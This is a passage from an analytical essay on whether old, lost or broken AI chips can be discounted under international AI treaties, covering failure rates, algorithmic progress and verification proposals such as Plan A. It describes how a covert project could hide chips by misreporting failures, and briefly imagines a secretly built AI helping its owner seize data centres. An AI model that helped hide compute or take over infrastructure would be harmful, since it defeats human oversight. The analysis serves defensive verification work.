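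The A100's record is more worrying. OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4's training, but outside estimates suggest it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the draft treaty's upper limit, on roughly 25,000 A100s. The 47,500 A100s in the Plan A example could repeat that training run in about a month at 50% utilisation. They would need about 54 megawatts, twice as much as H100s with the same total speed, so inspectors would have a better chance of noticing them.

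DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer with restricted chips can produce a strong model well after American companies have moved to much larger clusters. DeepSeek would have needed about 4,900 A100s at 40% utilisation to do the same training in the same 57 days. This would have been expensive and awkward, but many companies owned more A100s than that.

Developers already use old chips to train less ambitious models. When Epoch AI widened its count from frontier models to all notable ones, the longest gap between a chip's release and its last recorded use rose from 4.5 years to 6.5 years. A covert developer who wanted a model slightly above a treaty limit would also be training a less ambitious model.

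New chips can also fail at training. IFP reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, although it had trained successfully on Nvidia's H800. Huawei's chips were less reliable, and their software often had faults that were hard to fix. A ten-year-old A100 with well-tested software could be a safer choice for a large run than a new chip that few people know how to use.

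Frontier life is also a poor guide to how long chips would stay useful under an agreement, because it depends on competitors continuing to build larger clusters and train larger models. If an agreement stopped them, a hidden stock of A100s would no longer fall further behind the largest permitted runs each year. In 2020, A100s could already complete a larger run than a 10²⁴ FLOP limit would allow without an exemption.

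## How a fixed stock's value changes as the field moves

The last premise of the case for discounting is that old chips become a negligible share of the world's computing power. This happens quickly as long as factories keep making more and better chips. But the models an old stock can train may keep improving even as its share shrinks to almost nothing. Which change matters more to a verifier depends on the danger the agreement is meant to prevent.

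### Two yardsticks

A stock's relative value is its share of the computing power held by the whole world, or by the leading developers. This matters most if the danger is that the stock's owner gets ahead of others, for example if a state wants more capable military AI than its rivals. The stock's absolute value is its ability to train a model with some fixed capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Other people's chips might help them defend against such a model, but wouldn't make it harder to train.

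Both yardsticks start with the working chips. Adding the survival fraction, S(t), to the usual formula for training FLOP gives what a stock can perform in a year:

C(t) = N × S(t) × p × u × Y

Here N is the original number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip, u is utilisation and Y is the number of seconds in a year. The two values are then

relative value = N × S(t) × p / (W × gᵗ)

absolute value = C(t) × aᵗ / F

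W is the peak speed of all the world's chips at the start, and it grows by a factor of g each year. F is the FLOP needed at the start to reach the capability, and algorithmic progress divides F by a each year. A stock with an absolute value of 1 needs exactly a year to train the model.

Take a stock of 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation, about what Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3. When new, it can perform

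100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. This stock could do more than two such runs a year. After five years at an annual hazard of 9%, the surviving 64% of the chips can perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which is still enough for a run the size of Grok 4's.

### How fast the share falls

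The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Sales are not the same as the total in use. But if sales keep growing at a steady rate, most of the total is always recent, and it ends up growing at the same rate. At 2.5-fold a year, the world total would grow 98-fold in five years. The stock's share, compared with its starting value, would be

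0.64 / 98 ≈ 0.65%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the chips sold worldwide by early 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The 100,000 H100s would therefore start as a little under 0.7% of the total and end as about 0.004%, or one part in 23,000. Most of this decline would come from growth in the total rather than from failures, since the share would fall to about 1% of its starting value even if every chip survived.

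A fixed stock's relative value depends on what the verifier compares it with. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's installed AI compute tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the leading public-sector AI supercomputers have grown more slowly, at 1.9-fold a year.

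| Compared with | Growth a year | Share left after five years (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading public-sector supercomputers | 1.9-fold | 2.6% |
| Worldwide chip sales | 2.5-fold | 0.65% |
| World's installed total, at the 2025 rate | 3-fold | 0.26% |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4-fold | 0.06% |
| Frontier training runs | 5-fold | 0.02% |

Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely, because chips need factories, power and buyers. If it slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the stock would keep about 8% of its starting share after five years. But a stock can drop down the rankings quickly. In September 2024, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents was the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI. The largest site's capacity has doubled about every seven months since August of that year.

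Old chips lose relative value even faster when they are used to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for this work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. A covert project might need thousands of agents to do research or write software, and its H100s would lose almost four fifths of their relative value for this work in a year.

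### How the same chips do more useful work

The absolute value of the stock moves in the opposite direction. With the historical estimate of a threefold fall each year in the FLOP needed, the chips that survive for five years do

0.64 × 3⁵ ≈ 155

times as much useful work as the whole stock did when new. "Useful work" here means training towards a fixed capability, since the number of arithmetic operations has fallen by more than a third.

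Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability initially takes 10²⁸ FLOP. When new, the stock would need eight years to train it, which is longer than most developers would wait. Two years later, the remaining chips could train it in about 13 months, and after another year they could do so in less than five months. An owner who waited two years before starting would finish long before one who started immediately and kept using the original method.

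With a constant hazard rate h, absolute value changes each year by a factor of a × exp(−h). It therefore falls only if

a < exp(h)

At a hazard of 9% a year, exp(h) is about 1.09, so chip failures would outpace algorithmic progress only if algorithms improved by less than about 9% a year. At 25%, roughly the worst rate on Titan, the limit is 28%. For chips in dry storage that fail at 1% a year, the limit is 1%. A threefold annual improvement is far above these limits.

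The stock gains value only if the covert owner obtains the better algorithms. If the owner gets them two years late, the gain after five years is 17-fold instead of 155-fold. If the owner never gets them and its own researchers find no improvements, the stock loses 9% of its value each year.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others on language models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but not the later stages that make the model better at particular tasks. Most newer estimates are higher.

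Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The number k is how much capability a developer gains from extra training, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since each family shares a training recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the FLOP needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

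exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold fall each year and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold fall, and they can't explain the difference. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

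A simpler method is to pick a level of capability and measure how much less training compute later models needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, does this for a series of scores on an index of ten tests. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels was about 60-fold. The paper's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

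Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher on benchmarks. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall 40-fold.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, considers MIRI's method unreliable because its results vary so much, from a twofold yearly fall in the training compute needed at one level of capability to a 30,000-fold fall at another. He also points out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and that newer "reasoning" models use more computing power to answer each question, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. That extra computing matters to the owner of a hidden stock, who has to run the model as well as train it. But Shah agrees that threefold is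 too low for this kind of progress. He predicted that the training compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, not far from MIRI's 20-fold.

MIRI measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed for a capability after somebody has first reached it. A developer who is catching up can train a model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the training. Distillation on its own doesn't help a developer get past the best existing model. A high catch-up rate is therefore appropriate if a verifier is worried that a hidden stock will be used to copy existing models, but it is too high for capabilities that nobody has reached.

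The Epoch AI article, whose author worked on several of these estimates, puts overall progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He thinks much of this progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms in the strict sense. The distinction mainly affects what the owner of a hidden stock has to obtain, since a data set can be harder to reproduce from a published paper than a method.

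The next table shows how much useful work the 100,000 H100s would do at different rates of progress, compared with when they were new.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2-fold | 1.8 | 6 | 20 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 21 | 155 |
| 6-fold | 5.5 | 165 | 5,000 |
| 10-fold | 9.1 | 760 | 64,000 |
| 20-fold | 18 | 6,100 | 2 million |

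The largest numbers are hard to believe. At 20-fold a year, in five years a single H100 could train in about nine days a model that now takes the whole stock ten months. Researchers measured the fastest rates over only a year or two, and the savings on any one capability must run out eventually. The threefold row is a reasonable cautious choice for a five-year forecast, and even the twofold row shows a 20-fold gain.

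### Gains that appear only at large scale

These calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of FLOP in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern language model, removed the main innovations one at a time and measured how much more training it needed. Most of the innovations individually saved less than half the FLOP. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the FLOP needed about eightfold. Adding estimates from other research for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold saving that the 2024 paper's threefold rate implies between 2012 and 2023.

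Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they compared designs at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's FLOP to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. When the researchers extended these trends to the typical large models of 2023, which took about 10²² FLOP to train, they could account for a 3,360-fold saving since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of the saving came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

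Small developers gained much less. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving since 2012 might be only 20-fold, or about 31% a year. At that rate, the surviving H100s would do about 2.5 times as much useful work after five years, instead of 155 times. Their absolute value would still rise, because 31% is well above the 9% needed to make up for failures.

A stock of 100,000 H100s is large by the standards of this research, however. It could perform a typical large training run of 2023 in about five and a half minutes, so its owner already benefits from every innovation that works at that scale. The owner might miss future innovations that help only in runs larger than the stock can perform. Someone with a few hundred chips would miss more of them.

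The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Transformers appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, simply because developers keep training larger ones, but the same series of models may show no yearly progress when compared with an earlier Transformer. A covert owner who already has Transformers can't gain by switching to them. If most past progress came from applying a few old ideas at ever larger scales, the owner of a fixed stock might benefit very little from such progress in future.

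That is risky to rely on because the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results extrapolate the measured trends by a factor of about 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has occurred. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on a standard test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies the compute needed for a given performance fell two- to fivefold a year without any increase in scale. Part of that gain may come from distillation, but a covert developer could use distillation too.

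### Three kinds of agreement

An agreement can change both g, the growth of the world's computing power, and a, the rate of algorithmic progress. The table applies the formulas to three simple cases over five years, with 9% of the surviving chips failing each year. In the second case, research restrictions slow algorithmic progress to 20% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Agreement | g | a | Share (start = 100%) | Useful work (start = 1) |
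|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts chip production | — | 3 | 100% | 155 |
| Restricts research | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.65% | 1.6 |
| Lets compute grow under supervision | 2.5 | 3 | 0.65% | 155 |

If chip production stops, a hidden stock's share of all working chips stops falling, because declared chips also fail and nobody can replace them. The hidden share would more than double in ten years if hidden chips in dry storage failed at 1% a year and declared chips in constant use failed at 9%. The fourth premise of the case for discounting is false under such an agreement. Halting production keeps new chips from reaching covert projects, but it also makes every missing old chip more important.

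A limit on the number of chips made each year has a weaker effect. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* attributes a 1.35-fold yearly improvement to the chips themselves and the rest of the growth to higher production. If factories kept making as many chips as in 2025, and each year's chips were 1.35 times as fast as the last, the world's total compute would still grow about tenfold in five years. The hidden stock would keep roughly 6% of its original share.

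Restricting research would slow the rise in the stock's absolute value but probably not stop it, because algorithmic progress of even 20% a year outpaces chip failures. A restriction also can't withdraw published methods, so a covert owner who starts out behind can keep improving until they have caught up with those. Verifiers would find a few researchers working on algorithms harder to detect than a data centre, but the research may need a data centre. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on computing power, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially, partly because some good ideas look unimpressive until they are tried at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and likewise found that the most important ones took large amounts of computing power to develop and test. A cap on the size of training runs might therefore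 restrict algorithmic research even in an agreement that doesn't mention it.

The third agreement makes the hidden stock unimportant in a race because supervised developers would stay far ahead of the hidden project. The agreement does nothing to stop the project from reaching a fixed capability, and supervised developers would help it if they published their methods or released their models.

### Whether to grow through chips or algorithms

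The AI Futures Project's Plan A is based on the view that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power doesn't. It therefore lets supervised computing power grow while strictly limiting algorithmic progress, so that most of the improvement in declared AI comes from computing power, which covert projects can't copy.

The formulas support the reasoning. Suppose an agreement allows the declared developers' "effective compute" (their computing power multiplied by the savings from better algorithms) to triple every year. They could get all of the growth from extra chips or all of it from better algorithms. After five years, if the algorithms leak immediately and the declared developers replace their failed chips, a hidden stock would have changed as follows:

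| | Growth from chips | Growth from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Share (start = 100%) | 0.26% | 64% |
| Useful work (start = 1) | 0.64 | 155 |

Growth from adding more chips is better for the verifier by both measures. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. The AI Futures Project expects such a project to progress slowly because it has so little of the world's computing power.

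Critics have questioned whether a hidden project would need the declared developers' algorithms. One reader asked what would stop it from reinventing the methods they had agreed not to use. If it improved its algorithms threefold every year on its own, while declared developers relied entirely on 2.5-fold annual growth in chips, its effective compute would grow slightly faster than theirs. After five years its share would be about 1.6 times as large as at the start, despite the failed chips.

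A project with 0.25% of the world's chips seems unlikely to match the past progress of the whole field, especially if important ideas need large experiments. AI systems that can do research themselves might change that. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such systems could improve their own software so quickly that a lack of hardware would no longer hold them back. The Epoch AI article argues that limited computing power makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out. The risk is greater if the agreement begins late, because by then a covert project might already have a capable automated researcher to copy.

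Another reader objected that the hidden share of computing power might be the wrong measure. By one rough estimate, a human brain does about as much computing as a single H100, so hundreds of thousands of H100s might be enough for a dangerous system even if the rest of the world had far more. Nobody knows whether that estimate is right, and having enough hardware doesn't give the owner the algorithm. Still, the objection is reasonable, because a small hidden share can show that a covert project would be far behind, but not that what it could build would be harmless.

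Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, worries instead about the extra supervised chips. He calls them "dry tinder" because governments or companies could quickly turn them to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the world would have 98 times as much of it to misuse after five years of the agreement. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of its plan could limit chips instead of algorithms, and that this would be easier to enforce. Verifiers would then have to search more thoroughly for old chips, since each one they missed would keep more of its relative value.

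## How verification proposals treat older, lost and broken chips

The main verification proposals differ a good deal in how they treat old and missing chips. Chips reported dead create an accounting problem for all of them, because a verifier who can't examine such a chip has only the owner's word that it no longer works.

### The smallest run that inspectors can detect

Shavit proposes that each chip's firmware (its built-in software) should occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of an owner's chips and compare the saved copies with the owner's training records. If 6% of the chips in a fleet had taken part in a forbidden run and still held a copy, inspecting 75 chips would give a 99% chance of finding at least one.

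Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and a chip without the right firmware keeps no record for them to check. Shavit accepts that the scheme therefore cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on the untracked chips already sold.

The training formula gives a rough figure for that bound. One H100 performs about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in a year at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation. A verifier could be sure of detecting every year-long run above the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP only if it knew that nobody held more than about 64 untracked H100-equivalents. If someone held 15,000, the bound would rise to about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times the outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute.

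Shavit suggests that the importance of older chips "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Better new chips make the bound smaller relative to the largest training runs, though they don't lower the bound itself. Shavit hopes that dangerous new capabilities will come from those largest runs, which are more likely to need large numbers of chips that inspectors can monitor. That may well be true when a capability first appears, but a few years later, better algorithms could allow a run too small to detect to produce the same capability.

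Ordinary computers also raise the upper bound on covert computing power, since a developer could in principle link many of them together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could link that many in secret, so old data-centre chips are the more serious gap in verification.

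Baker and colleagues avoid part of the problem by focusing on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes smaller projects. This is the scope of their research, not a proposed legal limit, but the amount of training it covers depends heavily on the chip generation. In 90 days at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 2,000 V100s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP, 2,000 A100s about 2.4 times as much, and 2,000 H100s nearly eight times as much. A legal limit on the number of chips would therefore allow owners of new chips to do much more training than owners of old ones.

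### Counting by performance

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this inconsistency by counting chips in H100-equivalents. Its chip controls apply to clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which is the total speed of about 51 A100s or 127 V100s. Eight B200s exceed that limit. Older chips count for less only because they are slower, so an A100 that still works in 2035 will count for as much as it does now.

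Scher and colleagues propose monitoring training above 10²² FLOP and banning it above 10²⁴ FLOP, regardless of the hardware used. They set these limits cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Several recent models are not far above the proposed ban threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The parties could lower the limits later to account for better algorithms, which would make old chips more important. If they cut the upper limit threefold every year to match the historical rate of algorithmic progress, it would be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. Eight A100s could reach that in less than a year, so verifiers would have to search for much smaller stocks than when the agreement began.

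Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power-use monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblower reports. One of the institute's researchers has since guessed that such a search would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The researcher expects that number to fall as verifiers find more chips and others break, but knows of no good estimate of how quickly they break.

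The failure rates measured so far suggest that breakage would help only modestly:

| H100-equivalents missed at the start | Left after ten years at 3% a year | Left after ten years at 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,400 | 4,100 |
| 500,000 | 370,000 | 200,000 |

The researcher's guess spans a factor of 50, while the choice of failure rate changes the result by less than a factor of two. A verifier would therefore learn more from a better search than from a better estimate of chip lifespans. Even 4,100 chips, the smallest number in the table, could reach the upper limit in about six days.

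An agreement might also leave many old chips without a legal use. One reader of the institute's proposal worried that drug cartels could buy them and start their own AI projects. The reply was that owners could still use monitored chips to run today's models, so a strong legal market would remain. That market would give commercial owners a reason to keep old chips on the register, but it would do less to persuade a government that wanted a secret reserve.

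Some critics of a long halt want the authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with the same number of chips as a covert project, to find out what the covert project could achieve. The institute's researcher has mixed feelings about this, partly because the supervised project could itself be dangerous. The authorities would also have to estimate how many hidden chips still worked. If they assumed too high a failure rate, they would give the shadow project too few chips and underestimate the danger from the covert project.

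### The chips missing from Plan A

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's full account of Plan A, describes a scenario in which governments delay creating superintelligence until 2040. In this scenario, owners declare their chips and keep them at audited locations, which a news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), calls "whitesites".

The group expects governments to miss 1.5% of existing chips, and has also estimated how much a deliberate covert project could obtain. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both governments acted competently, the project could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project later.

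With the scenario's world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, the estimates are:

| | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| All untracked chips, if verifiers trace 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |

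The covert project in the scenario has only a third as many chips as the median estimate, so it is a fairly mild case by the group's own reckoning. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post listing ideas for further research, Larsen (2026) says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

A project that began collecting chips a year before the agreement could take many that were fairly new, and the plan may run out of time before those chips are old. According to the news summary, Plan A assumes that untrackable computing power will become feasible after about ten years. At a failure rate of 3% a year, about three quarters of the hidden chips would still be working by then.

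Plan A relies mainly on two other things to contain a covert project: the growth of supervised computing power, which reduces the project's share, and better detection. A member of the group says that by 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and can inspect AI work without exposing its secrets. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many of the verification systems it needs do not exist yet.

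The hidden share could also rise suddenly. Plan A deliberately sets up "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's declared chips if the agreement collapses. If the two sides destroyed 99% of the declared chips in 2029, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents would jump from 0.25% of the world total to about 20%. A verifier who had ignored those chips because of their small share would have made a serious mistake.

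### Would the hidden chips break first?

One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argued for a more drastic agreement, in which governments would destroy many existing chips along with the factories and machines that make new ones. The reader believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use, and that a covert project would then be unable to replace them. The reader did not remember the group's analysis of covert projects covering this, but thought it might. The replies discussed whether governments would have an incentive to cheat and did not address the five-year figure.

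The figure is worth testing because it is the first premise of the case for discounting. "Mostly break" is vague, so the table shows results for two possible meanings, as well as for the rates of 3% and 9% a year. The calculations start with the scenario's 500,000 H100-equivalents and assume constant use from the beginning of 2029.

| Failure rate | Working at the start of 2034 | Working at the start of 2040 |
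|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 430,000 | 360,000 |
| 9% a year | 320,000 | 190,000 |
| Half fail every five years | 250,000 | 110,000 |
| Four fifths fail every five years | 100,000 | 14,000 |

The bottom row implies a hazard rate of 32% a year, far above the plausible range. Even at that rate, the 14,000 chips left in 2040 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days. The objection would be much stronger if nearly all the chips wore out soon after their fifth year, but Google's eight-year-old TPUs are evidence against this.

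Failures matter more if the covert project is trying to outpace a rival. One of the scenario's authors thought that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give little strategic advantage under Plan A, because supervised projects would have far more. If governments had dismantled the chip industry, the same GPUs might be enough. By 2040 their owner could have improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research. The author wasn't sure which way the comparison would go.

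The reader thought Plan A was more exposed. Under Plan A, large data centres and a robot industry would already exist, and a secretly built AI could help its owner take them over. Without them, the owner would have to build factories and robots first, and other countries would probably notice. This is a good reason to doubt that a large share of the world's chips would automatically bring power. It is less reassuring if the danger needs little industry, such as a biological weapon.

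The disagreements partly come from what each proposal counts:

| | What the proposal counts | Treatment of old or hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Individual chips | Expects old untracked chips to matter less as hardware improves |
| Scher and colleagues | H100-equivalents and training FLOP | Weight chips by speed, with no reduction for age |
| Baker and colleagues | Use of thousands of chips for months | Define their scope without distinguishing generations |
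| AI Futures Project | Shares of the world's computing power | Expects a hidden stock to fall behind as supervised computing power grows |

Shavit and the AI Futures Project rely on old chips losing value relative to newer ones. The institute's researcher relies partly on chips breaking, but doesn't assume a particular rate. None of these positions justifies removing a working chip from the count.

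### Dead chips on paper

Even a complete register becomes less reliable as owners report failures. Suppose an owner declares a million H100s, 3% of them die in the first year, and the owner reports a loss of 9%. The report would be plausible because it matches the figure from Meta's Llama 3 log, but 60,000 of the chips reported lost would still work.

| First year | Chips |
|---|---|
| Failures reported | 90,000 |
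| Chips that really died | 30,000 |
| Working chips missing from the register | 60,000 |

If a country with a million chips lost 3% a year but reported losing 9%, it could hide 60,000 working chips in the first year. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten hours. If an initial search had already missed 1.5% of the million chips, or 15,000, the false reports would add four times as many. After five years without replacements, about 235,000 working chips would have been falsely reported as lost.

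Shavit assumes that the inspected party will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. It could do this by listing working chips as dead, as long as the failure rate it reported was believable. Inspectors who randomly sampled the register would miss these chips because they wouldn't think to look for them. Some proposals would have chips report their own locations, but a missing report wouldn't show whether a chip was dead or had been switched off.

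One remedy is to compare failure rates between owners. In a fleet this large, chance would rarely change the number of failures by more than a few hundred, so the difference between 30,000 and 90,000 would need an explanation. The explanation could be innocent, since heat and a faulty resistor greatly raised failure rates on Titan. Verifiers would therefore have to compare chips of the same model and age, with similar cooling and workloads. They could also ask for fault logs and the location of each failed chip, because genuine failures often cluster in hot places or in one production batch.

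Such comparisons can expose large false claims more easily than small ones. If the true rate is 3% and the verifier accepts anything up to 4%, an owner of a million chips could misreport 10,000 of them every year without raising suspicion. That many H100s could reach the draft treaty's upper limit in under two and a half days.

### Checking that dead chips are dead

A more reliable rule would require owners to keep every dead chip until inspectors have had the chance to see it. The register would record each chip's serial number, and inspectors would ask to see a random sample of those listed as dead. An owner that had reported working chips as dead and moved them elsewhere couldn't produce them.

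Detecting missing chips takes few inspections. The next table shows how many supposedly dead chips inspectors must request for a 99% chance of choosing at least one that is missing, assuming 30,000 chips have actually failed.

| Working chips falsely reported dead | Share of reported deaths that are false | Chips to request |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 67% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3% | about 140 |
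| 100 | 0.3% | about 1,350 |

By comparison, 100 H100s would need about eight months to reach the upper limit. Inspectors could therefore examine less than 5% of the dead chips and still catch almost any false claim large enough to matter quickly. They would have to test the chips as well as read the serial numbers, since a working chip reported as dead would otherwise pass. Owners might claim to have already recycled a missing chip, so the agreement would have to forbid disposal before inspection.

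Once inspectors have seen a dead chip, someone has to make sure it isn't repaired, because independent repair companies can restore some faulty accelerators. An owner could return dead chips to the manufacturer, which could check the serial numbers against its sales records. That wouldn't work for restricted chips in China, which Nvidia cannot legally service. Inspectors could instead watch the owner destroy the chips. For new chips, the institute's researcher suggests that inspectors at the factory count components at each stage of production and check that defective ones are properly disposed of.

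Destroying a dead server deprives an honest owner of parts that could repair others. A reasonable compromise would be to destroy only the accelerator chip and let the owner keep the fans, power supplies and network equipment. Owners could repair a faulty accelerator if it stayed on the register as a working chip in the meantime.

The register also needs to list chips individually, because owners often discard working ones. If 9% of the chips in GB200 systems die at random and the owner scraps every two-chip board with a dead chip on it, nearly half of the chips on the scrapped boards will still work, or about 82,000 in a fleet of a million. Titan's operators also removed many GPUs as a precaution before they failed. An inspector who assumed that everything in the scrap store was dead would miss these working chips, even if the owner had reported everything honestly.

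Shavit compares his scheme with how inspectors track nuclear material. They weigh and measure material that factories process in bulk, so their accounts never balance exactly, and they have to decide how large a discrepancy is suspicious. Accelerators are easier to account for because each is a separate object with its own number, so in principle inspectors could explain every loss.

That depends on the register being right at the start. Friedman objects that the parties to Plan A would still have to trust each other's initial declarations of computing power. Manufacturers' sales records provide a partial check, and a close match between them and a declaration would be good evidence for chips sold recently to large, well-known buyers. Records are likely to be worse for older generations, whose chips may have passed through several owners. An owner that leaves a chip off the first declaration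 never has to report it as dead, and inspecting the scrap store will not reveal it.

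## When an older generation can safely be discounted

Inspectors can use a scrap store to find out what happened to chips that an owner once declared. For chips that nobody declared, a verifier has to decide how hard to look. Whether a generation's age is a good reason to stop looking depends on how much training the stock can still do before its last chip fails.

### What a stock can do before it dies out

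Suppose the chips in a stock fail at a constant hazard rate h and the owner can't replace them. If the stock trains continuously, its speed falls with the number of working chips, so after t years it runs at exp(−ht) times its present speed. Adding up the work from now until then gives

total by year t = (yearly output / h) × (1 − exp(−ht))

Yearly output here means the FLOP that the stock would perform in a year at its present speed. As t grows, the last bracket approaches 1 and the total approaches a ceiling:

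lifetime output = yearly output / h

This is the work the present chips would do if each ran for exactly the average remaining life, 1/h. If the ceiling is below the amount of training that an agreement forbids, ageing alone makes the stock safe, because its owner can't finish the forbidden run even if nobody ever finds the chips. If the ceiling is above that amount, the stock reaches the limit after

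t = −(1/h) × ln(1 − limit / lifetime output)

and it is safe only if inspectors would find and stop it sooner.

The formula overstates the danger if wear makes chips fail faster as they age, and understates it if the owner can repair them.

### A hundred thousand old A100s

Take 100,000 A100s that their owner bought five years ago, with a hazard of 9% a year and 40% utilisation. About 64,000 still work, and their yearly output is

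64,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Dividing by 0.09 gives a lifetime output of about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Limit on training | Time for the stock to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty) | A day and a half |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about the size of Grok 4's training) | 2.2 years |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | Never |

The last limit seems to be higher than any that has been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four set a strict limit on training, at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. This stock could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁷ in 4.9 years, so ageing alone would not make it safe to discount under any of the four.

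### How long "never" lasts

The 10²⁸ result applies to a limit set in FLOP. If the parties are instead worried about a capability that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today, the stock could eventually be enough, because algorithmic progress reduces the FLOP needed. If that requirement falls threefold each year, it drops below the stock's remaining lifetime output after about 15 months.

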